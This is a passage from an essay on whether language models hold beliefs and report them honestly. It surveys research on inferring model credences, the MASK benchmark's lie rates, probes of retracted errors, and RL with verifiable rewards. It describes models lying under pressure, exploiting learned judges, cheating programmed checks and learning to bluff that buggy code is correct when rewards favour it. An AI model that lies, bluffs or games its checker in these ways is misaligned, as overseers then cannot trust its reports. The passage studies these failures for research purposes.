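The predictions were scored by concordance, which is how often they correctly rank a pair of patients, one whom the model chose to screen and one whom it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weak models scored much lower.

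These scores don't seem to come from fitting the formula to each kind of question. When Smolin and Wilder estimated the formula without any of the bets, or without one whole setting, it still predicted the omitted decisions accurately for the best models. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest model they examined, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

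Predicting the reports from the decisions matters most for honesty because it gives us a belief to compare with what the model says. If a model's bets and votes implied that Jamie was 80% likely to be a werewolf, but it reported 10%, we would have reason to doubt the report. Nothing in this study gave the models a motive to mislead. For the best models, the stated probability alone predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as all the available answers combined. Smolin and Wilder also checked whether the decisions contained information about the true outcome that $z$ left out, which could happen if a better-informed state were guiding them. They found very little such information in capable models.

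But the models had nothing to win or lose. Their bets and votes were more text, and a model that consistently predicted what one careful doctor would write could also pass the test. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

### Beliefs that shift during reasoning

A further experiment tested how far such a belief belongs to a model as a whole. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reasoned about 30 cases from every setting. For each case, the model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning and gave a probability five times after each one. About half of the variation in a model's probabilities for the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Its decisions were easier to predict from probabilities that followed the same reasoning as the decision, but probabilities that followed different reasoning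 still helped.

So different conversations with one model can involve somewhat different beliefs, even without a change of character. Since the evidence in each case stayed the same, these shifts came from chance differences in the reasoning. They don't show the models revising their views in response to evidence, which a truth-seeking aim in conduct would require. They also complicate any test of honesty that compares a statement from one conversation with a belief from another.

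### Statements under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this kind. Its 1,500 prompts give a model some incentive to say something false. One of its propositions concerns the American poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A prompt might have the model write a press statement for an official who wants the rate to look lower. The researchers also ask the model about the same fact neutrally, several times, in separate conversations. If the replies agree, they count as the model's belief. The model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief, and it is inaccurate if the belief is false.

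Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were usually more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but also tended to lie more (correlation with honesty −0.60). TruthfulQA and similar tests can't reveal this pattern because they score only whether answers are true.

Newer models can do much better. The top honesty score on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard is 96.28 out of 100, though the weakest models score in the low 40s. But this is the percentage of cases in which a model doesn't lie, including when it evades the question or has no consistent belief. Such cases make up roughly 25–35% of responses, so a model with a score of 96 may state its belief plainly only about two-thirds of the time. A model that evaded every question would score 100. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The MASK Benchmark* suggested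 a score that leaves these cases out. The benchmark's creators replied that this would be equally valid, but that they had worried about comparing models on different sets of examples.

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports a lie rate of 1.90%, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5. These figures aren't comparable with the 63% for Grok 2, because xAI regraded the test so that obvious role-play doesn't count as lying. Developers can also train for honesty directly. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), a language model judges how deceptive an answer is during training, and the company lowers the reward accordingly. A low lie rate may then tell us more about prompts like those in the test than about situations nobody trained for. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one researcher's results, reports that most of seven newer models still fit the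 old trend. Two were much more honest than their training compute would predict, and were also among the most accurate.

Smolin and Wilder's results give MASK's method some support because they show that a capable model's answer to a neutral question predicts its decisions. But pressure might change what a model believes as well as what it says. *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes a Rochester Institute of Technology audit with more than 40,000 questions about films and novels. None of the models could always tell its own true statements from its false ones, and Gemini and DeepSeek accepted falsehoods nearly half the time after subtle prompting from a user. MASK avoids prompts that offer new evidence, but a model can also yield to pressure without any. A better test would have the model make a decision within the pressured conversation. If the model wrote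 that poverty was below 5% but then planned food aid for 11%, the statement would look much more like a lie.

### Taking back a wrong answer

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, looked inside models for the belief behind a particular answer. When asked for a politician born in New York City, one model answered "Hillary Clinton", although it could correctly say where Clinton was born in a separate conversation. Yang and Jia collected many such errors from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, put each error back into the model's reply and let it continue. The models took back between 1.5% and 26% of the errors, depending on the model and the type of question.

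A model might let a wrong answer stand because it believes the answer at the time, or because it recognises the error but doesn't say so. To test this, the researchers trained a probe on right and wrong answers to ordinary quiz questions, with no retractions in the training data. The probe separated the models' correct answers from their errors poorly, but it was much better at predicting which answers they would retract. The models mostly retracted the answers that the probe classed as wrong.

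Yang and Jia then changed the activations at the last token of the answer. Shifting them towards "wrong" made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, including correct ones, and shifting them towards "right" made the models retract almost none. Without any shift, Llama 3.1 8B stopped right after its answer 74% of the time on the questions about politicians and similar figures. After a shift towards "wrong", it almost always continued, often by adding a detail such as the person's birthplace, which gave it a chance to detect the error.

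This is strong evidence that the state affects what the model does, as Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use requires. It also suggests that most of these errors were mistakes rather than lies, even though the model had the right information. Similarly, a person who knows that Canberra is Australia's capital may still blurt out "Sydney" in a quiz and briefly believe it.

MASK could therefore count some sincere errors as lies. A model under pressure may contradict its neutral answer while its internal state marks the new statement as true. Yang and Jia studied small models that weren't under pressure to deceive, so we don't know how often this happens. Researchers could find out by applying Yang and Jia's probe to MASK's prompts.

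### Doubts about degrees of belief

Philosophers call degrees of belief "credences". In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who attribute credences to models usually mean it literally. Keeling and Street think models may well have credences, but they find the evidence inconclusive. They also argue that even if models have credences, the common ways of measuring them could be unreliable.

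One way to estimate a model's credence is to ask it the same question many times. If it names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 attempts, researchers infer a credence of about 95%. But lowering the temperature would raise that count, presumably without making the model more confident. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, which was standard in training, and drawing from all possible tokens. Even then, they say, we have no positive reason to think the frequencies reveal a credence.

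They also object that the kind of formula Hofweber and colleagues use counts only replies of assent and dissent. It leaves out "unlikely" just as it leaves out nonsense, although "unlikely" expresses an opinion. There is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of the word "yes" with a 12% probability of the word "probably". Rewording the question can also change all these numbers.

Smolin and Wilder's method avoids some of these problems. They used a temperature of 1 and inferred each belief from many differently worded questions instead of relying on a single phrase. But Keeling and Street distinguish between a behaviourist, who takes a "credence" to be a number that summarises a pattern of choices, and a mentalist, who takes it to be a real state of mind that helps cause those choices. Keeling and Street think AI researchers usually mean the second. They noted that a behaviourist would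 look for consistent choices as evidence, which Smolin and Wilder have now found. Yang and Jia's experiment is closer to what a mentalist would look for, because changing an internal state changed the behaviour. However, the experiment concerned whether the model takes an answer to be right, not how confident it is.

### Coherence without truth

The sceptical argument concludes that imitators have no beliefs. If interpretationists are right, the most capable models do have beliefs, at least about kidney patients and werewolves. This threatens the premise that a state with no aim at truth can't be a belief, because a state can organise a system's choices whether or not it aims at truth. It doesn't threaten the premise that imitation supplies no such aim. Smolin and Wilder didn't compare models before and after their later training, so we can't tell from their results what imitation contributed.

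Suppose a model judges the risk of kidney disease entirely by star sign. It gives every Scorpio an 80% risk, recommends screening them all and accepts bets on them at matching odds. It could score as well on concordance as a kidney specialist, because concordance compares the model's answers only with one another, not with patients' actual health. The model would have a belief to be honest about, and would be lying if it told a Scorpio not to worry, but that belief would not tend to track who is ill.

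*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) builds this separation into its definition of a belief as a representation that guides the model's response and is "not necessarily what the model holds to be true". The researchers told models that the capital of France was New York and then asked for the capital, so that "Paris" and "New York" were competing answers inside the network. Strengthening one of the two representations steered the final answer in 66.7–85.4% of attempts. The "New York" representation was also stronger when the researchers attributed the claim to *Encyclopaedia Britannica* than to an anonymous Reddit post, which is modest evidence that these states respond to a source's reliability even when the claim is absurd.

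An interpretationist may object that the definition requires rationality and the star-sign model isn't rational. A rational believer's choices fit together, but her beliefs also change when the evidence does. Smolin and Wilder tested only whether the choices fit together, because they kept the evidence in each case fixed. They could test whether the model responds to evidence by adding diabetes, a common cause of kidney disease, to a patient's record and then, separately, changing his birthday. A doctor would raise her estimate because of the diabetes but not the birthday, while the star-sign model's estimate would change only with the birthday.

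## Training on answers that a checker can grade

The model that judged kidney disease by star sign would soon change if someone graded its predictions against who turned out to be ill. Imitation training includes no such grading. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*) that this leaves an imitator with nothing to be right about.

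Sutton argues that prior knowledge is a first guess about something, so it must be possible to check the guess against a fact. A forecaster who predicts rain can see whether it rains, but nothing in a language model's set-up determines whether what it said was the right thing to say. "There's no ground truth," he told Patel, so there can be no prior knowledge either. In his view, models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

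Patel replied that anything able to predict trillions of words must have some model of the world those words describe. He added that a model makes a real prediction when it predicts the next token, and training corrects it when it is wrong. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world does in response.

Patel's second reply is better than Sutton allowed. A chemist's notebook records that the mixture turned blue, and a chess record gives the result of the game. A model that learns to predict those tokens is predicting events as reported by people who saw them. But when a report is wrong, a model that predicts the error gets a lower loss than one that predicts what happened.

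Sutton's argument is stronger for models that have finished training, since a surprise no longer changes their weights. But Patel pointed out that such a model can still abandon one approach to a maths problem mid-answer and start again.

Sutton also uses "ground truth" for two different things. One is an event the learner predicts and then observes, which is connected to truth. The other is reward, since he says the right thing to do in reinforcement learning is whatever gets reward. By that definition, a chatbot that gets high ratings through flattery has said the right thing. Adding a reward to an imitator therefore gives it a truth-seeking aim only if the reward depends on truth.

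Sutton made an exception for mathematics after Patel mentioned that a language model had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and suggested that it must have had the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton agreed that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, because mathematics is mostly computation, but said that the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned from experience. His exception covers a large part of what developers now train models to do.

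### Grading eight answers to one question

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes how it trained a model with verifiable rewards. It started from a base model that had learned only by imitation, skipped the usual stage of copying example solutions, and called the result R1-Zero. For each question, the model wrote a group of answers with their working. A program then checked each final answer and gave it a reward of 1 or 0. (A second reward, for setting out the answer in the required format, doesn't matter here.)

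Training then reinforces the answers that did better than the group's average. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and there are $G$ answers, the advantage of that answer is

$$A_i = r_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j.$$

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at 17 × 24, and two of them end in 408. The average reward is 2/8, or 0.25:

| Final answer | Attempts | Reward | Advantage | Advantage as DeepSeek scales it |
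|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 2 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Anything else | 6 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The last column divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.433 here. This gives more weight to rare successes. A single right answer among 16 would get +3.87, while each of 15 right answers among 16 would get +0.26.

The training step makes every token in the two successful attempts a little more probable and every token in the other six a little less probable. DeepSeek limits how far one step can go and penalises the model for drifting too far from a recent version of itself. The model learns only from its own attempts and the program's grades, without being shown how to multiply.

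The method depends on some attempts succeeding. If all eight are wrong, their scores all equal the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. In the simplest case, where one adjustable number controls the chance $p$ of a right answer and there is no extra scaling, the average push towards right answers is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.19 in the example above, but only about 0.01 for a problem the model solves once in a hundred attempts. DeepSeek used groups of 16 attempts, which would contain no right answer to such a problem 85% of the time.

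R1-Zero trained for 10,400 of these steps, with 32 questions in each. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, its score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. These results were well above the average for human competitors, though later models have scored far higher.

The answers also became much longer. DeepSeek reports that the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and that it suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often. In one example, it squares both sides of an equation, gets an awkward expression with $x^4$, and writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." In the printed excerpt, the model then starts over by squaring both sides of the same equation. The remark may have led to a correction later, but a model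 can also write such things without having noticed anything.

DeepSeek's later R1 model reasons in a chatty first person because the company trained it on examples written that way, which users found more engaging. DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and says that the vivid reasoning mainly reflects DeepSeek's own engineering. Announced doubts are therefore weaker evidence of truth-seeking conduct than a rise in the number of errors the model corrects.

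### Whether the checker adds knowledge

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that most gains like a rise in score from 15.6% to 77.9% come from drawing out what the base model could already do, rather than from new learning. They compared models before and after this training by counting a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts was right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$.

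An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters:

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on a first attempt, but it can no longer solve one problem that the base model could solve given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues found milder versions of this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that involve pictures. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

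More attempts also give a model more chances to guess the right answer, so the researchers read the working for 25 of the hardest school maths problems that a base model had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The base model also gave high probabilities to solutions written by the trained model, which suggests it could have produced them itself, but this check used only two problems.

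Distillation, a form of imitation training in which a small model learns to copy solutions written by a stronger one, did extend what the small model could solve. In these experiments, models learned something new from copying but mostly not from training with a checker, which is the opposite of what one would expect from Sutton's argument.

The result resembles that of the chess models, which outplayed their teachers at low temperature without learning any more chess. But lowering the temperature makes a model's most common answer more likely, while training with a checker makes the correct answer more likely. If a model asked for Australia's capital usually answers "Sydney" and only rarely "Canberra", the checker will still push it towards "Canberra". So even if training only redistributes probability among answers the model could already give, it does so using information that the model's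 own answer frequencies don't contain.

Some evidence suggests that mathematical reasoning needs less of this outside information than one might think. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, describe earlier work by Karan and Du, who matched the results of reinforcement learning without any reinforcement learning, by resampling a base model's answers using the model's own probabilities as a guide. In those tests, the probabilities learned through imitation must already have favoured sound solutions over unsound ones.

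Several papers from 2026 dispute the claim that nothing new appears. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the model became able to solve some of them but lost the ability to solve other problems, so the gains did not show in the total. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) found that a model given standard training lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and newly solved 5.4%.

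Some of this turnover would appear without any training. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so a second batch of attempts by the same untrained model would also solve a few problems that the first batch missed. A fair comparison would compare the trained model's results with that second batch.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that the dispute conflates several effects of training: keeping rare good solutions, making reliable ones more frequent, and finding new ones. It argues that an ordinary checker's reward makes reliable solutions more frequent when the model isn't at risk of losing a rare one. Finding new solutions is harder because, under the group method, a problem with no successful attempts produces no advantages. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning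 Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable curriculum can still take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

Bangera and Gupta looked for signs of new knowledge inside OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, using 13 copies saved at different points in its training on verifiable rewards. They inserted mistakes into correct solutions to school maths problems, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained probes to tell the altered solutions from the originals. For that kind of mistake, the probes' scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout training (0.5 is chance), while the model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The main internal change they found was at the final answer, not in the reasoning steps.

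If this holds more widely, models already have an internal signal for arithmetic mistakes before most of the training with a checker begins. But the evidence is slight. The first copy of the model came from step 200 of that training, so the comparison would miss any earlier change, and a gain of 3.3 points might not require much internal change. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, which is only three more of the 128 problems tested. Also, the model may not use the information that a probe detects.

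The knowledge in dispute here is only the ability to reach an answer, which is less than a belief. A student who gets a problem right once in 50 attempts, and can't tell which attempt it was, doesn't believe the answer, and wouldn't bet on it or use it in the next problem. If practice makes her right nine times in ten, and she starts to rely on the result, she has acquired a belief even though her teacher taught her no new method. So even if Yue and colleagues are right about where a model's reasoning comes from, training with a checker could still have given the model beliefs it lacked.

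### Proofs that nobody had written

DeepSeek left proofs out of its training questions because a program cannot easily check whether an ordinary written proof is correct. A proof written in a formal language such as Lean avoids this problem. Lean's checker tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step fails. It needs no answer key, so it can accept a proof of something nobody previously knew to be true.

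In late 2026, OpenAI published machine-checked proofs, found by its models, of results that mathematicians had not been able to prove. These proofs refute the claim that language models only repeat what people already know. No source contained the proofs, so the models could not have produced them by choosing the answer that most sources gave.

Models do still combine methods they learned from people, but so do human mathematicians, and most new proofs use old techniques. Gopnik's view that reasoning models reproduce patterns of reasoning found in text is compatible with their proving a new theorem. But she used that view to explain why such models aren't aiming at truth, and the explanation no longer works, because a system that uses borrowed methods to reach a true conclusion nobody held is following the argument rather than the opinions of the people it learned from.

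The proofs don't show whether imitation or reinforcement learning was responsible for them, because the models were trained with both. A formal check establishes only that a conclusion follows from the axioms, so someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended.

### How much of the training is still imitation

Whether these models count as "trained mainly by imitation" depends on what one measures. DeepSeek's published figures allow a rough estimate for R1-Zero. The base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The reinforcement stage produced 10,400 × 512, or about 5.3 million, answers. At the maximum length allowed, these would total about 0.21 trillion tokens, so the stage added at most 1.4% to the earlier total. Each of those tokens takes more computation because the model has to write it before learning from it, but the whole stage probably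 used no more than a few per cent of the computing power. By that measure, R1-Zero was trained overwhelmingly by imitation.

The share has probably grown a lot since. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that companies seemed to be spending more computing power on reinforcement learning than on imitation, though he was going by what people said on social media. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, says that the resources needed for a complete version of the later training are rising quickly, much as they did for the imitation stage around 2023. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations each. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the company confirmed this total includes reinforcement learning, but there is no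 breakdown. The public evidence doesn't settle whether imitation still takes most of the computing power for the leading models.

The imitation stage has also kept improving. Raschka (2026) concludes this in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* from OpenAI's measurements of how well its base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, predict unseen computer code.

The amount of computing power each stage uses is a poor guide to what it contributes. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss from the first stage doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, even though a model learns there, among other things, to solve science problems and to be honest. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of his figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and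 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The companies measure loss on different text, and the index scores come from differing test settings, so small gaps in loss or score mean little.

Counting information makes the checker's contribution look small. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit, and R1-Zero received about 5.3 million of them after its base model had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or nearly three million tokens per verdict. But those verdicts changed how the model used what it had learned by imitation. So a model can get much of its skill from a checker even when most of its information came from imitation.

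Developers also combine the two kinds of training. To make the final R1 model, DeepSeek had an earlier version answer many questions, kept the correct answers, and trained the model to copy about 600,000 of them. Another model judged some of the answers that a simple program couldn't. The final model was thus imitating text selected largely for being correct, which is close to one of the conditions under which Hofweber and colleagues thought an imitator might have beliefs.

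### Truth and the answer key

A checker rewards any answer that passes its check, and how reliably a passing answer is true depends on the check. For arithmetic such as 17 × 24, a passing answer is almost certain to be true. But DeepSeek's training questions also included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, nearly a third of them in biology, for which the program only compared the model's choice with an answer key written by a person. If the key had listed "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" as a correct answer, training would have rewarded the model for choosing it. For questions like these, a verifiable reward measures agreement with an examiner, who is usually more reliable than the internet but can still be wrong.

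Tests of computer code have a different weakness. To build some of its tests, DeepSeek had a model generate candidates, threw out those that failed correct programs, and kept those that caught known bad ones. A program with a new kind of mistake could still pass. DeepSeek avoided using learned models as judges for its reasoning tasks, because it had found that a model in training learns to exploit such judges. (Models also learn to cheat some programmed checks.)

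The objective is therefore to pass the check, and the sceptic could argue that a state serving this objective tracks what the checker accepts instead of what is true. The vault example has the same structure, where the owners watching the video play the checker's role. Wherever the checker is right, the answers it accepts are the true ones, and in arithmetic it is nearly always right.

However, a model that aims to pass the check can still have beliefs, just as Herrmann and Levinstein's investor can while aiming at profit. Their point is stronger here than it was for predicting text, because an imitator can often lower its loss by predicting a mistake, whereas a model graded by a sound checker never gains by making one. When the check is hard to fool, tracking the truth is usually the most practical way to pass it, so we should expect training to favour states that have that function.

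### Overturning what one has learned

A model might acquire accurate states in this way and still never question them. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a post from an Anthropic research fellowship, proposes that truth-seeking is the ability to use reasoning to challenge the beliefs that training has stored in a model's weights. This is close to what the sense of conduct requires. The post's example is a chatbot in 1543 that was trained on church writings. A clergyman asks it about Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun.

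One version of the chatbot is dishonest, because it reasons that Copernicus's theory is probably right but tells the clergyman it is false to avoid annoying him. Another concludes that the theory is false because it contradicts the Pope, and says so. This version is honest, but like the man with the encyclopedia, it has not looked beyond its source. A third reasons that astronomical observations are better evidence than the Pope's word, and answers that the theory may be true, depending on how well it predicts new observations.

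The example separates honesty from truth-seeking well, but the definition doesn't say when a model should challenge what it has learned. A model that reasoned its way from 408 to a wrong answer would satisfy it. The definition could require the change to be towards the truth, but according to the post, this is hard to measure outside subjects like mathematics. The post therefore lists seven ways of failing to seek the truth, such as hiding confusion, repeating common wisdom and writing too vaguely to be proved wrong, and looks for a test of each.

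The test for confirmation bias is the most ingenious, because it needs no answer key. If a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of rain, and expects that an hour's thought will bring her to 80%, she ought to be at 80% already. For a rational reasoner, the average belief after reasoning should equal the belief before it:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[p_{\text{after}} \mid p_{\text{before}}\right]=p_{\text{before}}.$$

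If a model's reasoning regularly moves its confidence in a claim from 70% to 80%, or from 30% to 20%, it has confirmation bias, because the reasoning strengthens whatever view the model started with. The post reports that models with more of this bias do worse at forecasting events and reviewing academic papers. Passing the test is not enough, because a model that never changes its mind passes perfectly. The chatbot that defers to the Pope, for example, would have no confirmation bias by this measure.

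When the researchers trained a model on one of these tests and evaluated it on another, the training was useless or harmful about half the time. Across different sets of instructions to the models, accuracy at forecasting had no correlation with accuracy at judging academic papers. This suggests that truth-seeking is not a single habit, because a single habit learned on one test should improve results on the others.

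Forecasting is an especially good test of Sutton's view because forecasts can be checked against what happens. The researchers rewarded a model according to the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so stating their real estimate gives the lowest expected penalty. The training improved the model's calibration and made it better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Outside forecasting, it also made the model somewhat less inclined to avoid unwelcome conclusions.

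Another reward had wider effects. A model received it for mentioning the considerations that a human writer had raised, with no penalty for adding others or reaching a different conclusion. The trained model did much better on new subjects and on other measures. It seemed to get better at thinking of considerations, though not obviously better at weighing them. Adding the forecasting reward afterwards worked poorly.

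The post presents all this as preliminary, and some of its measures rest on a doubtful standard. For instance, it validates its consistency test against a public chatbot ranking based on users' votes. A measure that agrees with users' preferences can't show that a model has moved from pleasing people to finding out what is true.

R1-Zero's results are another reason not to expect much carry-over. It scored 77.9% on competition mathematics but answered only 30.3% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Reasoning can't supply missing facts such as the rare birthdays. It could help with a popular error such as the one about knuckles, because a model may have stored the medical evidence as well as the folklore. But the model would have to treat the question as one that needs working out, and training on mathematics doesn't specifically teach it to do that.

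## Rewards that make bluffing pay

Tests can show that a program has a bug, but they usually can't show that it has none, because it may still fail on an input nobody tried. A developer who rewards a model for judging programs can therefore check a verdict of "faulty" but usually has to take a verdict of "no bugs" on trust. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when such rewards teach a model to say that faulty programs are fine.

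In one of their examples, a function should return a given term of a sequence such as 1, 3, 5, 7, 9. They planted a bug by changing $n-1$ to $n-2$ in its formula. A model that answers "correct" doesn't have to supply anything else, but one that answers "buggy" has to supply a counterexample, an input for which the function returns the wrong term. For the fifth term, the original function returns 9 and the altered one returns 7, so the checker accepts that input.

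The reward is $r$ for answering "buggy" with a counterexample that works, zero for answering "buggy" with one that fails, and $b$ for answering "correct", whether or not the program is correct. A model that bluffs by calling a buggy program correct therefore always receives $b$.

### The break-even point

Let $p$ be the share of the model's counterexamples that work. An honest attempt at a buggy program then earns $pr$ on average. As in DeepSeek's method, training reinforces answers that earn more than the average for their group. If $k$ of the $n$ answers in a group are bluffs and the rest are attempts, their expected advantages are

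$$A_{\text{bluff}}=\frac{n-k}{n}(b-pr),\qquad A_{\text{attempt}}=\frac{k}{n}(pr-b).$$

Every mixed group therefore favours the attempt on average if $pr$ is larger than $b$, and the bluff if it is smaller. This gives the rule that honesty survives when $pr/b$ is above 1. With $p = 0.77$, $b = 1$ and a group of four bluffs and four attempts, it works out as follows:

| Pay for a working counterexample ($r$) | Average pay for an attempt ($pr$) | $pr/b$ | Advantage of a bluff | Prediction |
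|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.924 | 0.92 | +0.038 | Bluffing spreads |
| 1.5 | 1.155 | 1.16 | −0.078 | Honest verdicts survive |

The break-even value of $r$ is 1/0.77, or about 1.30. If $r$ is 1.2, a model that can prove its case 77% of the time still learns to bluff, because bluffing always succeeds.

The figure of 0.77 comes from logic puzzles that Bottman and Oblomkov used as a stand-in for code because they could generate as many as they liked and know every answer. Each puzzle gives facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows. For example, the goal D follows from the facts A and B and the rules "C if A and B" and "D if C". If the second rule is "D if E" instead, D doesn't follow. A model that answers "doesn't follow" has to list everything that does follow, and a checker can verify the list. The researchers gave a reward of $b$ for an unproved "follows" so that it would represent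 "correct".

They trained models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters on the puzzles, on code and on school mathematics. No run that started with $pr/b$ above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest verdict at most 20% of the time. They define "honesty" as the share of buggy programs that a model calls buggy, and use equivalent measures for the other tasks. These measures cover only what the model says, so a model could score badly because it didn't know the right answer.

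### Why some runs recover and others dip

Some runs that started just below the break-even point recovered. On the puzzles, two runs had almost the same ratio as the first row of the table. After 100 steps of training, one gave the honest verdict 76% of the time and the other 35%. At a ratio of 0.95, the honest-verdict rate in all four runs fell to between 6% and 48%, then climbed back to between 68% and 85%, but at 0.80 every run collapsed.

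The recoveries happen because the checker rewards only attempts that work, so practice raises $p$. With $r$ at 1.2, the model needs a success rate of 1/1.2, or 83%, for attempts to earn more than bluffs. In the four runs at 0.95, the rate rose from 77% to 86–87%. But while the model is improving, bluffs are replacing its attempts, and once it stops attempting it gets no more practice. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. Before the runs on a set of harder puzzles had finished, they recorded a forecast that each run at a ratio of 0.92 had a 4–13% chance of recovering. None of the three runs at that ratio recovered.

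To test this explanation, they also ran a lottery that gave honest verdicts a reward of $r$ at random, with a probability equal to the model's original success rate, whether or not the supporting evidence was valid. The average reward started out the same as with a real checker, but the model gained nothing by improving. All nine lottery runs below the break-even point collapsed. Of the nine matching runs with a real checker, five survived, two collapsed and two ended in between. In lottery runs where the model kept making attempts, its success rate stayed at about 77%. The reward had to depend on valid evidence for the model to get better at finding it.

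Runs just above the break-even point have a different problem, which comes from the programs that really are correct. On those, "correct" is the right answer and earns more than "buggy", so training makes the model likelier to say it. Early in training, this change affects its verdicts on buggy programs almost as much. Honest verdicts therefore increase from the start only if

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b}>1+\kappa.$$

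Here $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate weighted toward programs the model is undecided about, and $\kappa$ measures the pull from the correct programs. For one code model with 3 billion parameters, $\kappa$ was about 0.92 before training, so the reward for an attempt had to be nearly twice the reward for a bluff. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that this model called buggy fell from 66% to 26% in ten steps, reached zero, and had recovered to 39% by step 100. The pull fades because the model soon calls nearly all the correct programs correct, and it learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same reward.

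When the researchers trained the same model only on buggy programs, the dip disappeared, and after ten steps the model called 92% of those programs buggy. After 30 steps, it also called every correct program buggy.

Training on buggy programs also affects verdicts on correct ones, so rewarding the honest verdict too much backfires. At a ratio of 3, two code models called 93% and 87% of buggy programs buggy, but the share of correct programs they called correct fell from 80% to 45% and from 74% to 52%, respectively. These false alarms earned no reward, since a correct program has no counterexample. They spread because training on the buggy programs pushed the models so strongly towards answering "buggy". At a ratio of 2, both models judged correct programs about as well as before.

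Bottman and Oblomkov's remedy is to start with a high reward and lower it once the model's success rate is high enough. On the easier puzzles, they trained a model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, which raised its success rate to 87%. They then cut $r$ to the level that had given the untrained model a ratio of 0.95, and the model stayed 89–99% honest for another 100 steps. On the harder puzzles, the high-reward phase rewarded only answers with valid evidence. Three runs then stayed at least 67% honest at a reward level where three runs without that phase had fallen to 4–15%.

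### What the collapsed models still represent

A model that answers "follows" to every puzzle may have lost the ability to tell the puzzles apart, or it may still have it but no longer report the result. To find out which, Bottman and Oblomkov used a probe that they had trained before any reinforcement learning. It read the model's activations at the end of the puzzle, before the model began its answer, and was 99% accurate. They applied the same probe, unchanged, to ten models that had collapsed on the easier puzzles.

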